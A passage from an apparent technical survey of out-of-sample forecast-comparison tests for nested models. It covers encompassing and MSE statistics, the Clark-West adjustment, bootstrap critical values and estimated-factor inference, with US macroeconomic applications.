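$$\text{MSE-F} = 2\,\text{ENC-F} - \frac{\sum(e_1-e_2)^2}{\text{MSE}_2} = 4.75 - 5.94 = -1.19.$$

MSE-F penalizes the larger model for the whole gap between the two forecasts. ENC-REG adjusts for the size of the gap, because it is approximately ENC-F divided by the square root of 5.94, which is the sum of squared gaps divided by the MSE. ENC-F does neither. If the factor were useless, this ratio would average only about 0.34, so a value of 5.94 is evidence that the estimated coefficient is not just noise, and ENC-F reflects that evidence.

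The evidence comes largely from the estimation period, though. Suppose the factor has variance one and is unrelated to the target's lags, and its estimated coefficient barely changes over the forecast period. The figures then imply that the forecaster used a coefficient of about 0.22, while about 0.09 would have fitted the forecast period. Dividing the second by the first gives the combination weight, 0.4. The coefficient of 0.22, estimated from 300 months, has a t-ratio of nearly 4, while the 0.09 has a t-ratio of about 1. The ENC-F result is strong because it combines a clear relationship in the estimation period with a weak one of the same sign afterwards.

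The combination weight also follows directly from the two F-type statistics:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{ENC-F}}{2\,\text{ENC-F} - \text{MSE-F}}.$$

This is useful for reading studies that publish the test statistics but not the weight.

### The Clark-West adjustment

When the factor is useless, the gap between the forecasts is pure noise, and it raises the larger model's expected MSE by the average squared gap. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed subtracting this amount before comparing the models. For each forecast, they compute

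$$g_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (f_{1t}-f_{2t})^2\right],$$

then divide the mean of $g_t$ by its standard error and compare the result with the normal values of 1.282 or 1.645.

The gap between the forecasts is also the gap between the errors, apart from its sign, so $(f_1-f_2)^2 = (e_1-e_2)^2$. Expanding $e_2^2$ as in the earlier comparison of MSEs then gives

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 + (e_1-e_2)^2 = 2e_1(e_1-e_2).$$

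So $g_t$ is twice $c_t$. Doubling a series does not change its t-ratio, so the Clark-West test is ENC-T with normal critical values. Clark and West acknowledge this but prefer to describe the test as a comparison of MSEs corrected for noise.

In the example, the larger model's adjusted MSE is $1.01 - 0.05 = 0.96$, which is 0.04 below the benchmark's. The forecaster could not achieve this accuracy. The best combination of the two forecasts had an MSE of 0.992, and the larger model's MSE would be 0.98 even with the true coefficients. When the factor matters, the adjustment removes the factor's real contribution to the gap along with the noise. The adjusted figure is useful for the test, but it does not measure forecasting performance and should not appear in a table of relative MSEs as if it did.

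The normal approximation is fairly good and nearly always leads to too few rejections. Clark and West checked it for 400 combinations of the number of added regressors (1 to 20) and $P/R$ (20 values from 0.1 to 20). With expanding windows, 1.282 was always between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the correct distribution. With rolling windows there were four exceptions, all with a 90th percentile of 1.29. A test with an intended size of 10% should therefore have a true size between about 5% and 10% in large samples. Clark and West stress that they observed this pattern in computed tables and have not proved it.

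Their simulations supported this. In each of 48 settings with one-step forecasts, the adjusted test, with an intended size of 10%, rejected a true null in 5% to 10% of samples, with a median of 8%. The median for the unadjusted comparison of MSEs was below 1%, so it also detected useful predictors much less often. One of their designs imitated growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) and the Chicago Fed's activity index. With 80 quarters for the initial estimates and 40 forecasts, the adjusted test detected the index's contribution in 97% of samples and the unadjusted test in 58%.

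They also applied the test to the actual series. The benchmark was a one-lag autoregression of GDP growth, and the larger model added the latest four quarterly values of the Chicago Fed's index. The initial estimates used 67 quarters, and the 80 forecasts covered 1985–2004.

| Estimation window | Autoregression MSE | MSE with the index | Relative MSE | Adjusted t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.01 | 2.07 |
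| Expanding | 3.80 | 3.67 | 0.97 | 2.07 |

The adjusted test rejects the null at the 5% level in both rows, even though the two models' MSEs are nearly equal. The adjustment was about 1.0 to 1.1, more than a quarter of the larger model's MSE, because that model estimated four extra coefficients from short samples. The implied combination weight on the larger model's forecast is about 0.48 with the rolling window and 0.56 with the expanding one. The index therefore seems to contain information about growth, but using the larger model's forecast at full weight would have improved accuracy little or not at all. The backtest slightly favored the index because Clark and West took the series from the bank's website, and the index's own weights reflected data from later years.

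The normal approximation can also cause a forecaster to miss evidence that a predictor adds information. Clark and West compared monthly stock-return forecasts from a constant with forecasts that also used the dividend-price ratio. With an expanding window, the adjusted t-ratio was 1.17, which is below the normal critical value of 1.282 but above the correct 10% critical value. The evidence is still weak, because the t-ratio was only 0.04 with a rolling window. Using the exact tables for one-step forecasts takes no extra effort.

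### Size and power in simulations

Clark and McCracken tested the statistics on artificial data from two linked series. In the simpler design, the target depended on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.3 and on the previous value of another series with a coefficient $b$. They set $b$ to zero to measure size and to 0.1 or 0.2 to measure power.

With the correct critical values and number of lags, the tests had roughly the intended size. For $R = 100$ and $P = 20$, ENC-F rejected a true null 11.0% of the time and MSE-F 10.7%, against an intended 10%. ENC-T rejected 13.5% of the time because its variance estimate is imprecise when there are few forecasts. With normal critical values and 100 forecasts, ENC-T rejected 6.5% of the time and MSE-T only 2.0%. A standard Diebold-Mariano test of a factor model against its own benchmark is therefore very unlikely to produce a false positive,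 but a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the factor adds no information.

The next table shows how often each test detected the second series when $b$ was 0.2, a value at which that series explained about 5% of the variance that the autoregression left unexplained. The initial sample had 100 observations, and Clark and McCracken adjusted the critical values so that every test rejected a true null exactly 10% of the time.

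| Test | $P=10$ | $P=40$ | $P=100$ | $P=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENC-F | 49% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
| MSE-F | 41% | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| ENC-REG | 30% | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| ENC-T | 27% | 58% | 85% | 98% |
| MSE-T | 21% | 43% | 69% | 90% |
| Full-sample F-test of $b = 0$ | 75% | 84% | 94% | 99% |

ENC-F was the most powerful of the forecast-based tests, and its advantage was greatest when there were few forecasts. This fits the explanation above, since a short forecast period provides little information by itself and ENC-F also uses information from the estimation period. MSE-F was more powerful than ENC-T for short forecast periods and less powerful for long ones. MSE-T was the least powerful throughout.

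McCracken compared only the two tests of equal accuracy, MSE-F and MSE-T, using small effects and large samples. With two added regressors and $P = R$, MSE-F detected the effect 28% of the time at the 5% level, and MSE-T 13%. MSE-T did better with enough added regressors or a long enough forecast period, but this is of little concern to a forecaster adding a single factor.

The full-sample F-test outperformed all the forecast-based tests because the relationship in these simulations was stable and the test used every observation. Its advantage depended on knowing the right number of lags. In one experiment, Clark and McCracken let AIC choose separate lag lengths for the two series in the target's equation. The full-sample F-test, with an intended size of 10%, then rejected a true null 20.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for ENC-F and 11.6% for MSE-F. The lag search fitted noise in the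 same data the F-test used, whereas the forecast-based tests used errors from a later period.

### When the autoregression has too few lags

Forecast-based tests do not protect against the effects of omitting a relevant lag from the benchmark. In Clark and McCracken's other design, the target depended on its own last two values. The second series had no predictive value of its own but depended on the target's past, so its latest value had a correlation of 0.57 with the target's second lag. If the autoregression included only one lag, the second series could stand in for the missing one.

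The Schwarz criterion, another name for BIC, often made this mistake. With 100 observations it chose one lag 67% of the time, and with 200 it did so 24% of the time. AIC chose one lag 13% and 0.6% of the time. The table shows how often ENC-F rejected the true null at an intended 10%:

| Initial observations | Forecasts | Two lags (correct) | Lags chosen by AIC | Lags chosen by Schwarz criterion |
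|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 11.5% | 15.9% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 40 | 10.8% | 16.2% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 10.5% | 18.1% | 47.0% |
| 200 | 40 | 11.0% | 11.8% | 22.5% |

More forecasts made the problem worse, because the second series did improve on the one-lag autoregression and a longer forecast period made that improvement easier to detect. Rejecting that benchmark was correct, but it was not evidence that the series added information beyond the target's own past. The full-sample F-test did about as badly, rejecting 33.1% of the time with $R = 100$ and $P = 40$.

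A composite factor can cause this kind of false positive because it can easily be correlated with distant lags of the series being forecast. Stock and Watson's 2002 benchmarks had at most six lags, but more distant lags seem to matter for prices, wages and money. Some of the factor's apparent contribution to inflation forecasts may therefore have come from lags that the autoregression left out.

The obvious check is to repeat the test with a longer autoregression, such as one with 12 monthly lags. If the factor's contribution disappears, the forecaster can add the lags and leave out the factor. Clark and McCracken also tried four lags throughout, twice as many as the target needed. Every test had less power, but the results were otherwise similar.

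### Unemployment and inflation

Clark and McCracken used the tests to find out whether unemployment helps forecast US inflation. They forecast the quarterly change in consumer price inflation excluding food and energy. The benchmark had two lags, and the larger model added two lags of the change in unemployment among prime-age men. The initial estimates used 115 quarters, up to early 1987, and the 46 forecasts ended in the third quarter of 1998.

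| Test | Statistic | 10% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| MSE-F | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| MSE-T | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| ENC-F | 5.19 | 1.02 |
| ENC-REG | 1.70 | 1.09 |
| ENC-T | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Full-sample F-test | 8.11 | 2.34 |

The larger model's MSE was 0.412, 2% lower than the autoregression's 0.420. This reduction was not significant in either test of equal accuracy, but all three encompassing tests rejected the null. The ENC-T result is marginal. Clark and McCracken also simulated critical values from an estimated model of the two series, and ENC-T was below the resulting value of 1.18.

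The statistics imply a combination weight of about 0.54. With that weight, the combined forecast would have had an MSE about 6% below the autoregression's, although a forecaster in 1987 could not have known the weight.

The very large ENC-F statistic is due in large part to the estimation period, when the coefficient on the latest change in unemployment was −1.21 with a standard error of 0.45. Clark and McCracken suggested that the forecasts gave weaker evidence than the full sample because the forecast tests had less power or the relationship had changed. Both models failed tests of coefficient stability. If the relationship was weakening, the ENC-F result would overstate how useful unemployment was by the end of the sample.

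### Longer horizons and unequal variances

The published ENC-F and MSE-F tables do not generally apply to forecasts of growth over the next year. Errors from overlapping forecasts are correlated, and so are the products of factor and error that determine $\hat\beta_t$. The random walk used to derive the limiting distribution therefore has a larger variance than the one used to compute the tables. If the true variance is $\kappa$ times the one used for the tables, the correct ENC-F critical value with one added regressor is $\kappa$ times the published value.

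The correction can be large. Suppose monthly growth is unpredictable, the target is average growth over 12 months, and the factor has a monthly autocorrelation of 0.8 that falls off geometrically. If the factor and the errors are independent, then

$$\kappa = 1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{11} 0.8^{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{12}\right) \approx 5.9.$$

At $P/R = 1$, the 5% critical value for ENC-F would be about 9.3 instead of the published 1.584. A forecaster who used the published value would conclude far too often that a factor adds information.

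Unequal error variances have a similar effect even for one-step forecasts. If the errors tend to be larger when the factor is far from its mean, as they might be in recessions, $\kappa$ is above one. It is three in the extreme case where the factor is normally distributed and the error variance is proportional to the factor's squared distance from its mean.

For ENC-T and MSE-T with a single added regressor, $\kappa$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the published critical values remain correct in large samples. With several added regressors it usually does not cancel. In small samples, the standard error is also hard to estimate when forecasts overlap. In simulations of forecasts 12 quarters ahead with $R = 100$ and $P = 40$, Clark and McCracken found that ENC-T rejected a true null 29.7% of the time instead of the intended 10%, even with critical values from the correct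 large-sample theory. The Clark-West test also rejects too often in small samples. Clark and West reported a rejection rate of 18.3% for 12-month forecasts with $R = P = 120$ and an expanding window.

A bootstrap avoids these problems by generating artificial data in which the factor is useless and computing the statistic on each data set. The version in the multi-step study works as follows:

1. Fit an autoregression to the target using the whole sample, without the other predictor. Fit a second equation for that predictor, using lags of both series.
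2. Correct the coefficients for the bias that affects autoregressions in small samples.
3. Draw residuals at random from the two equations, keeping each date's pair together, and use them to build artificial histories of both series.
4. Repeat the entire out-of-sample evaluation on the artificial data and record the test statistic.
5. Do this 999 times. The 90th percentile of the results is the 10% critical value.

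In the setting where ENC-T had rejected 29.7% of the time, it rejected 9.8% of the time with bootstrap critical values, and ENC-F rejected 10.6% of the time. ENC-F remained the most powerful test, but all the tests had much less power at long horizons. In a design based on interest-rate spreads and output growth, with the same sample sizes, ENC-F detected the spread's contribution 89% of the time one quarter ahead, 70% four quarters ahead and 34% twelve quarters ahead.

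They then used the bootstrap to test whether capacity utilization in manufacturing helped forecast inflation excluding food and energy over 1976–2004. The table gives their results, with relative MSEs calculated from the published root mean squared errors and weights calculated from the published test statistics.

| Horizon | Relative MSE | Implied weight | ENC-F p-value | ENC-T p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
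| 1 quarter | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 quarters | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 12 quarters | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A p-value is the share of bootstrap samples in which a useless predictor produced a statistic at least as large as the actual one. The results favor capacity utilization at every horizon, but the evaluation period includes the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, when activity-based forecasts did unusually well. The benchmark was an autoregression, which later proved easier to beat than models with a slow-moving inflation trend.

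Drawing residuals at random breaks any link between their size and the date, so this procedure does not preserve unequal variances. For the capacity utilization results, Clark and McCracken instead kept the residuals in their original order and multiplied each by a random number. *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) developed this idea into a method that also needs no equation for the predictor. It keeps all the predictors at their actual values and generates only a new target. For one-step forecasts, the forecaster multiplies each residual from the larger model by an independent standard normal draw and adds the results to the benchmark's fitted values, so large residuals stay at the dates where they occurred. For $h$-step forecasts, the forecaster first fits a moving-average model to the residuals so that the artificial errors have the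 same overlap as the real ones.

The same method works when a forecaster has tried several predictors and wants to report the best. The forecaster computes the statistic for every candidate on each artificial data set, keeps the largest, and takes the critical value from the distribution of those maxima. This makes the best of ten useless composites less likely to look significant by chance. The method still treats each predictor as observed data, although a composite factor is an estimate.

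## What changes when the factor is estimated

The critical values for ENC-F and MSE-F are derived under the assumption that the forecaster observes every predictor. A composite factor is estimated, so it contains noise. All its past values also shift slightly, and sometimes change sign, each time the forecaster recomputes it with another month of data. The proof behind the critical values doesn't cover a predictor whose past values change in this way.

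Later work filled this gap for one-step forecasts. In large panels, estimating the factor barely changes how often the tests reject a true null, and the main drawback is some loss of power.

### The factor's t-ratio in a full-sample regression

The simplest case is a single regression on the whole sample. In the earlier panel, the factor has variance one, every loading is 0.5, and the idiosyncratic parts are uncorrelated with variance 0.75. The average of $N$ such series, divided by 0.5, equals the true factor plus noise with variance $3/N$. Noise in a regressor biases its estimated coefficient toward zero. If the factor is unrelated to the target's lags, the least-squares estimate converges to $\beta/(1+3/N)$, which is 3% too small with 100 series and 23% too small with ten.

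Whether this distorts a confidence interval depends on how the bias compares with the standard error, which is about $\sigma/\sqrt T$:

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard error}} \approx -\frac{3\beta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt T}{N}.$$

More months make the bias larger relative to the standard error, because they reduce the standard error but not the noise in the average. With $\beta = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and 240 months, the bias is about 0.09 standard errors with 100 series and 0.8 with 10.

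Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, proved the general result for principal components. If $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero as the number of periods $T$ and the number of series $N$ both grow, the estimated coefficients have the same limiting distribution as if the factor had been observed, so the forecaster can use the ordinary t-ratio. For the full FRED-MD panel, with 807 months and 126 series, $\sqrt T/N$ is 0.23. The theorem describes a limit, so the forecaster can't tell from it whether 0.23 is small enough.

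This result was not obvious, because estimated regressors usually require a correction to the standard errors. Pagan showed in 1984 that the correction is needed when a first regression produces the regressor from the same $T$ observations. The first-stage error then shrinks at the same rate as the second-stage standard error, so it never becomes negligible. The noise in an estimated factor also shrinks as the number of series grows, so a large panel can make it negligible.

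A forecast interval needs more care than a t-ratio. Bai and Ng showed that the variance of the estimated conditional mean has two parts, one from estimating the coefficients and one from estimating the factor's latest value. The second part shrinks like $1/N$, and the forecaster can ignore it only if $N$ is much larger than $T$. In the example with 100 series, the second part is $0.2^2 \times 0.03 = 0.0012$, compared with roughly $1/240 = 0.004$ for each estimated coefficient. Both are tiny compared with the variance of the target's unpredictable part, which is one. Ignoring the error in the estimated factor would therefore barely change an interval for next month's outcome but would make an interval for the expected outcome somewhat too narrow.

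### Bias in smaller panels

Gonçalves and Perron (2011), in *Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models*, showed that when $\sqrt T/N$ approaches a positive constant instead of zero, the estimated coefficients are still normally distributed in large samples, but centered on the wrong values. If the factor is correlated with the target's lags, as it usually is, the coefficients on the lags are biased too, because the lags pick up part of the factor's effect.

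The bias is proportional to the factor's own coefficient, $\beta$, so there is no bias when the factor is useless, whatever the ratio of $\sqrt T$ to $N$. In large samples, a small panel therefore should not make a full-sample t-test of $\beta = 0$ reject too often when the factor is useless. It does make confidence intervals for $\beta$ unreliable and a useful factor harder to detect.

To correct the intervals, the forecaster can use a bootstrap that includes the estimation of the factor:

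1. Estimate the factor and loadings from the real panel. Build an artificial panel by adding randomly perturbed idiosyncratic residuals to the estimated common part, $\hat\lambda_i \hat F_t$.
2. Estimate the factor again from the artificial panel.
3. Build an artificial target from the fitted forecasting equation and its own perturbed residuals.
4. Regress the artificial target on the re-estimated factor and the other predictors, adjusting for the factor's new sign and scale.
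5. Repeat many times. The gap between the average artificial coefficient and the one used to generate the data estimates the bias, and the spread of the coefficients gives the interval.

A simpler bootstrap skips the first two steps and reuses the original factor. It is valid in the limit when $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero, but it can't reproduce the bias that arises when the ratio has a positive limit.

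The version of the bootstrap that Gonçalves and Perron proved valid multiplies each residual by an independent random number. This preserves differences in variance but removes any correlation between the residuals of different series, and the bias depends on that correlation. If the idiosyncratic parts of the series tend to rise and fall together, averaging removes less of the noise, and the bootstrap will usually understate the bias. This limitation matters for macroeconomic panels because they contain many near-duplicate series.

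*Bootstrapping factor models with cross sectional dependence* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2018) extended the method to idiosyncratic parts that are correlated across series. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the regression errors are also correlated over time. *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation* (Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron, 2015) proposed two ways of perturbing the residuals that preserve this correlation. In the paper's simulations, the share of confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient was closer to the intended level.

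### Weak factors and factors that are hard to tell apart

These results assume pervasive factors. If only ten of the 100 series in the example responded to the factor, the noise variance would be at least 0.3 instead of 0.03, because the other 90 series contain no information about it. A large panel can therefore measure a weak factor poorly.

*Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (Jiang and Yamagata, 2026) develops a bootstrap that allows each factor to have its own strength, measured by its own exponent $\alpha$. The bootstrap corrects the bias without estimates of these exponents, which a bias formula would require and which are hard to obtain. In the paper's simulations, the correction generally left less bias than the earlier bootstrap, but the root mean squared error of the coefficients was essentially unchanged. The correction is therefore more useful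 for confidence intervals than for improving the accuracy of the coefficients.

Another problem arises when two factors explain similar shares of the panel's variance. Principal components may then estimate the two factors well as a pair but mix them differently from one sample to the next. Forecasts that use both are hardly affected, but the coefficient on either one becomes hard to interpret. Jiang and Yamagata proposed a diagnostic that compares the variation due to this mixing, measured across bootstrap samples, with the ordinary sampling variation of the coefficient.

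In the application to US bond returns, the diagnostic was large for the fourth factor in data from before 2004. After 2004, the second factor showed little sign of mixing, so mixing does not explain why it was significant with normal critical values but only marginally significant with the bootstrap.

A forecaster who keeps only the leading component as the composite has no second component to make up for any mixing of the factors. If the first two factors are about equally prominent, the leading component could be almost any combination of them. This risk was probably modest in Stock and Watson's 2002 panel, where the first factor explained about 1.6 times as much of the variance as the second.

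### Why the out-of-sample critical values still apply

Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2016), in *Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated Factors*, proved the corresponding result for out-of-sample tests. If $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero, the difference between ENC-F and MSE-F based on recomputed principal components and their values with the true factors vanishes in large samples. The forecaster can therefore use the existing tables of critical values. The result also holds when the factor's effect is small, of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the loss of power against such effects disappears in the limit.

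Let $e_2$ be the larger model's error when it uses the true factor and $\hat e_2$ its error with the estimated factor. The benchmark's error, $e_1$, is the same in both cases.

**Isolate the difference.** Apart from a small adjustment for the change in the larger model's MSE,

$$\text{ENC-F}_{\hat F} \approx \text{ENC-F}_{F} + \frac{1}{\text{MSE}_2}\sum e_1\,(e_2 - \hat e_2).$$

A similar equation holds for MSE-F. It is then enough to show that the extra sums vanish.

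**The two forecasts are close.** At each date the estimated factor approximates the true one multiplied by a number that depends on the date and accounts for changes in sign and scale. (With several factors, the number becomes a matrix.) The average squared error of this approximation shrinks like one over the smaller of $N$ and $R$, and the proof establishes this for all the forecast dates together. When the factor is useless or nearly so, its estimated coefficient is about $1/\sqrt T$ in size. The noise in the factor is multiplied by this coefficient in the forecast, so its squared contribution is of order $1/T$ times the factor's squared error, and the sum over all $P$ forecasts goes to zero.

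**This step shows that the remaining products cancel.** Each term in the equation's sum is the gap between the two forecasts times the benchmark's error. That error is mostly news that nobody could have predicted from earlier data, so positive and negative products tend to offset each other. The step uses the condition on $\sqrt T/N$. Gonçalves and colleagues could not prove that the condition is necessary, and suspect it may be stronger than needed.

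The theorem has several demanding assumptions:

- The forecasts are one step ahead, so it doesn't cover the 12-month forecasts common in this literature.
- The factors are pervasive, and the forecaster knows how many there are.
- The benchmark contains no estimated factor. An autoregression meets this condition, but a model that already includes one composite does not, so the theorem does not cover a test of whether to add a second.
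- Each series' idiosyncratic part is uncorrelated with its own values beyond some fixed number of months. The proof also rules out very fat tails.

The theorem allows the error variance to change with the predictors, but the published tables assume it does not. Gonçalves and colleagues thought existing bootstrap methods that handle such changes would probably work with estimated factors, but they left the proof to later research.

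### How much power is lost

They then simulated an autoregression with one added factor. The target depended on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.5 and on the factor's previous value with a coefficient of zero or 0.3. The panel had 10 to 200 series, and the sample had 25 to 200 periods. For each setting they generated 100,000 data sets and ran the tests twice, once with the true factor and once with its estimate.

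The table shows their results for 100 periods, split equally between initial estimation and forecasting, with an intended size of 5%.

| Series ($N$) | ENC-F false rejections: true factor | Estimated factor | ENC-F power: true factor | Estimated factor | MSE-F power: true factor | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 5.9% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
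| 50 | 6.0% | 5.9% | 88.0% | 86.1% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| 200 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

Estimating the factor hardly changed the rate of false rejections. With at least 50 series or at least 100 periods, the rates with the estimated and true factors were almost identical, and even in the smallest samples they differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. With only 25 periods, ENC-F rejected a true null 9% to 12% of the time with either factor, so the high rate came from the short sample rather than the estimation.

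Even ten series were enough because, if nothing in the panel helps predict the target, a noisy composite of the panel is just another useless predictor. The critical values for an observed useless predictor should therefore be about right for it. The only remaining complication is that the composite's history changes as the forecaster recomputes it.

Estimating the factor lowers power, because noise in the estimate dilutes the factor's information. In this design the noise variance is about $2.25/N$ times the factor's variance, or 22% with ten series and 4.5% with 50. The loss of power also shrinks as the number of series grows. With 50 series, 50 periods and $P/R = 0.2$, the power of MSE-F fell by only 1.4 percentage points, from 41.7% to 40.3% according to the paper's text (its table gives 41.4% and 40.0%).

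The simulated panels were easier than real ones because their idiosyncratic parts were independent across series and over time. In the 2002 panel, the first factor explains 13.7% of the variance. With 126 series and uncorrelated idiosyncratic parts, a factor that explains this share would have a noise ratio of about 5%, similar to that of a simulated panel of 45 series. Correlation among the idiosyncratic parts would usually raise the noise, so the loss of power with FRED-MD is probably larger than the rows for 50 and 200 series suggest.

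### Forecasting the equity premium

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether macroeconomic factors help forecast the equity premium, measured as the monthly return on the S&P 500 minus the one-month Treasury bill rate. The benchmark was the premium's historical mean, which is an autoregression with zero lags. The factors came from a FRED-MD panel of 134 predictors, with data from March 1960 to December 2014. They tried all 255 combinations of the first eight factors and reported the ten with the lowest MSE for each evaluation period.

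The factor estimates use two dating conventions. Calendar dating uses April's data to forecast May's return, although statistical agencies don't publish most April figures until May. Release dating uses March's data, which a forecaster would have had at the end of April.

The second factor, which mainly reflects interest rates, was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The table shows its results when used alone. The relative MSEs and combination weights are calculated from the published test statistics, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

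| Dating and forecast period | Relative MSE | MSE-F | ENC-F | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, 1985–2014 | 0.985 | 5.52* | 7.14* | 0.82 |
| Calendar, 2005–2014 | 0.965 | 4.33* | 4.21* | 1.03 |
| Release, 1985–2014 | 0.996 | 1.47 | 2.25* | 0.74 |
| Release, 2005–2014 | 0.983 | 2.03* | 1.77* | 1.17 |

Release dating removed most of the evidence for the longer period. With calendar dating, the ten best models were all significant on both tests. With release dating, only two of the ten published models were significant on either test, and only six of the 255 models had a lower MSE than the historical mean. The evidence weakened less in 2005–2014, although the largest reduction in MSE fell from about 5% to 2%.

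The difference between the two conventions is a reason for caution about backtests with macroeconomic factors, but release dating may be too strict for the second factor. Interest rates are available daily, so an investor at the end of April would have known April's rates and could have built a composite of rates alone without waiting for employment or production figures. The second factor's value to an investor may therefore lie between the two sets of results.

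The first factor, which mainly reflects real activity and employment, appears in none of the four lists of best models, although it is the one that factor forecasters use most often. Adding only this factor would have produced no worthwhile improvement here, just as one factor had barely improved Stock and Watson's forecasts of output.

The asterisks also need to be read with some caution because the volatility of stock returns changes over time and may be related to the predictors. Gonçalves and colleagues warned that the asterisks do not account for the search over 255 models.

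### Tests with block averages as factors

The theorem for principal components assumes that the forecaster knows the number of factors, but researchers disagree about that number. Studies of the Stock-Watson data set and its successors have used anything from two factors to ten. Stauskas and Westerlund (2022), in *Tests of Equal Forecasting Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated CCE Factors*, avoided the problem by replacing principal components with the block averages that Karabiyik and Westerlund had used for forecasting. (CCE stands for common correlated effects, the name of the original method.)

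They proved that the critical values depend only on the number of averages, which the forecaster knows. If there are as many averages as true factors, ENC-F and MSE-F behave in large samples as if the forecaster had observed the factors. Unlike the theorem for principal components, this result does not restrict how fast $N$ grows relative to $T$.

If there are more averages than factors, the surplus averages act as useless regressors. Suppose there is one true factor and two averages, each equal to the factor plus a little noise. The difference between the averages is only noise, and its variance shrinks toward zero as the blocks grow. But rescaling a regressor does not change the least squares fit, so this tiny difference has the same effect on the test as a useless predictor of ordinary size. The forecaster should therefore use the critical values for two added regressors, even though the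 data contain only one factor.

Using too many averages reduces power somewhat, because the added noise makes a useful factor harder to detect and the critical values are higher. Using too few can also reduce power. A single average, for example, may respond mainly to a factor that is irrelevant to the target and miss a useful one. Using too few doesn't cause false rejections, however, because all the factors are useless under the null.

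The method allows for one kind of instability in the panel, a change in the loadings at some date before the first forecast. Such a change has the same effect as doubling the number of factors, so the tests still work as intended if there are at least twice as many averages as factors.

Stauskas and Westerlund applied the tests to forecasts of industrial production, employment and consumer prices, using 123 FRED-MD series grouped into eight blocks. The forecasts started in 1970, 1990 or 2008 and ended in March 2020. The published tables of critical values stop at four added regressors, so Stauskas and Westerlund simulated the values for eight. The eight block averages generally produced stronger evidence of predictive content than two principal components from the whole panel, and the ENC-F conclusions did not depend on the starting date.

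For production and employment, MSE-F gave different results. It was mostly positive and significant for forecasts starting in 1970 but strongly negative, in favor of the benchmark, for those starting in 1990 or 2008. Stauskas and Westerlund pointed out that a change in the factors' coefficients can produce large negative values, and that these coefficients can change only if the factors matter at some point. Using two-sided critical values, they counted most of the negative results as evidence that the factors had predictive content. This is a reasonable conclusion about the null hypothesis, but forecasts using the eight averages in those years were still less accurate than the benchmark forecasts.

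Their benchmark also had only one lag of the target, which is very few for monthly production or employment. Some of the evidence may therefore arise because the averages substitute for missing lags, as in Clark and McCracken's simulations.

With block averages, the critical values are still nonstandard and still depend on $P/R$. To address this, *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (Morico and Stauskas, 2025) develops tests for block averages that use normal critical values.

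## Encompassing tests that use ordinary normal critical values

The published critical values for ENC-F depend on $P/R$ and on the number of added regressors, and they are wrong for most forecasts of growth over the next year. Pitarakis proposed an encompassing test without these complications. Its statistic includes some extra noise, which makes it follow the standard normal distribution in large samples even though the models are nested. Most of the test's strengths and weaknesses come from that noise.

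### Splitting one of the two averages

The usual encompassing statistics compare the averages of $e_1^2$ and $e_1e_2$ over all $P$ forecasts. When the factor is useless, the two averages are almost identical, so the usual normal theory fails.

Pitarakis keeps the first average and changes the second. The forecaster picks a fraction $m$ other than one half, averages $e_1e_2$ separately over the first $mP$ forecasts and over the rest, and gives the two averages equal weight:

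$$d(m) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} e_{1t}^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{mP}\sum_{t\le mP} e_{1t}e_{2t} + \frac{1}{(1-m)P}\sum_{t>mP} e_{1t}e_{2t}\right].$$

The test statistic is $\sqrt{P}\,d(m)/\hat\omega$, where $\hat\omega$ estimates the standard deviation of $\sqrt P\,d(m)$. The test is one-sided, with a 5% critical value of 1.645.

Under the null, both errors equal the target's unpredictable part, $u$, apart from estimation error. Each early $u^2$ then has a weight of $1-1/(2m)$ in the overall average, and each late one has a weight of $1-1/(2(1-m))$. With $m = 0.4$ the weights are −0.25 and about 0.167. They cancel on average, because $0.4 \times (-0.25) + 0.6 \times 0.167 = 0$, but they leave a positive variance:

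$$\omega^2 = \frac{(1-2m)^2}{4m(1-m)}\,\phi^2,$$

where $\phi^2$ is the variance of the squared errors. The multiplier is about 0.042 for $m = 0.4$ and zero for $m = 0.5$, which is why the theory rules out an equal split.

Rearranging $d(m)$ shows what the split adds. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the early and late averages of $e_1e_2$, and $\bar c$ is the average of $e_1(e_1-e_2)$ as before, then

$$d(m) = \bar c + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-m\right)(A_2-A_1).$$

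The first term is the numerator of the usual encompassing tests, and the second is the added noise. When the factor is useless, $\bar c$ shrinks like $1/P$, so $\sqrt P\,\bar c$ goes to zero and the noise alone determines the distribution. When the factor is useful, $\bar c$ converges to a positive value, so $\sqrt P\,\bar c$ grows with $P$ until the test rejects.

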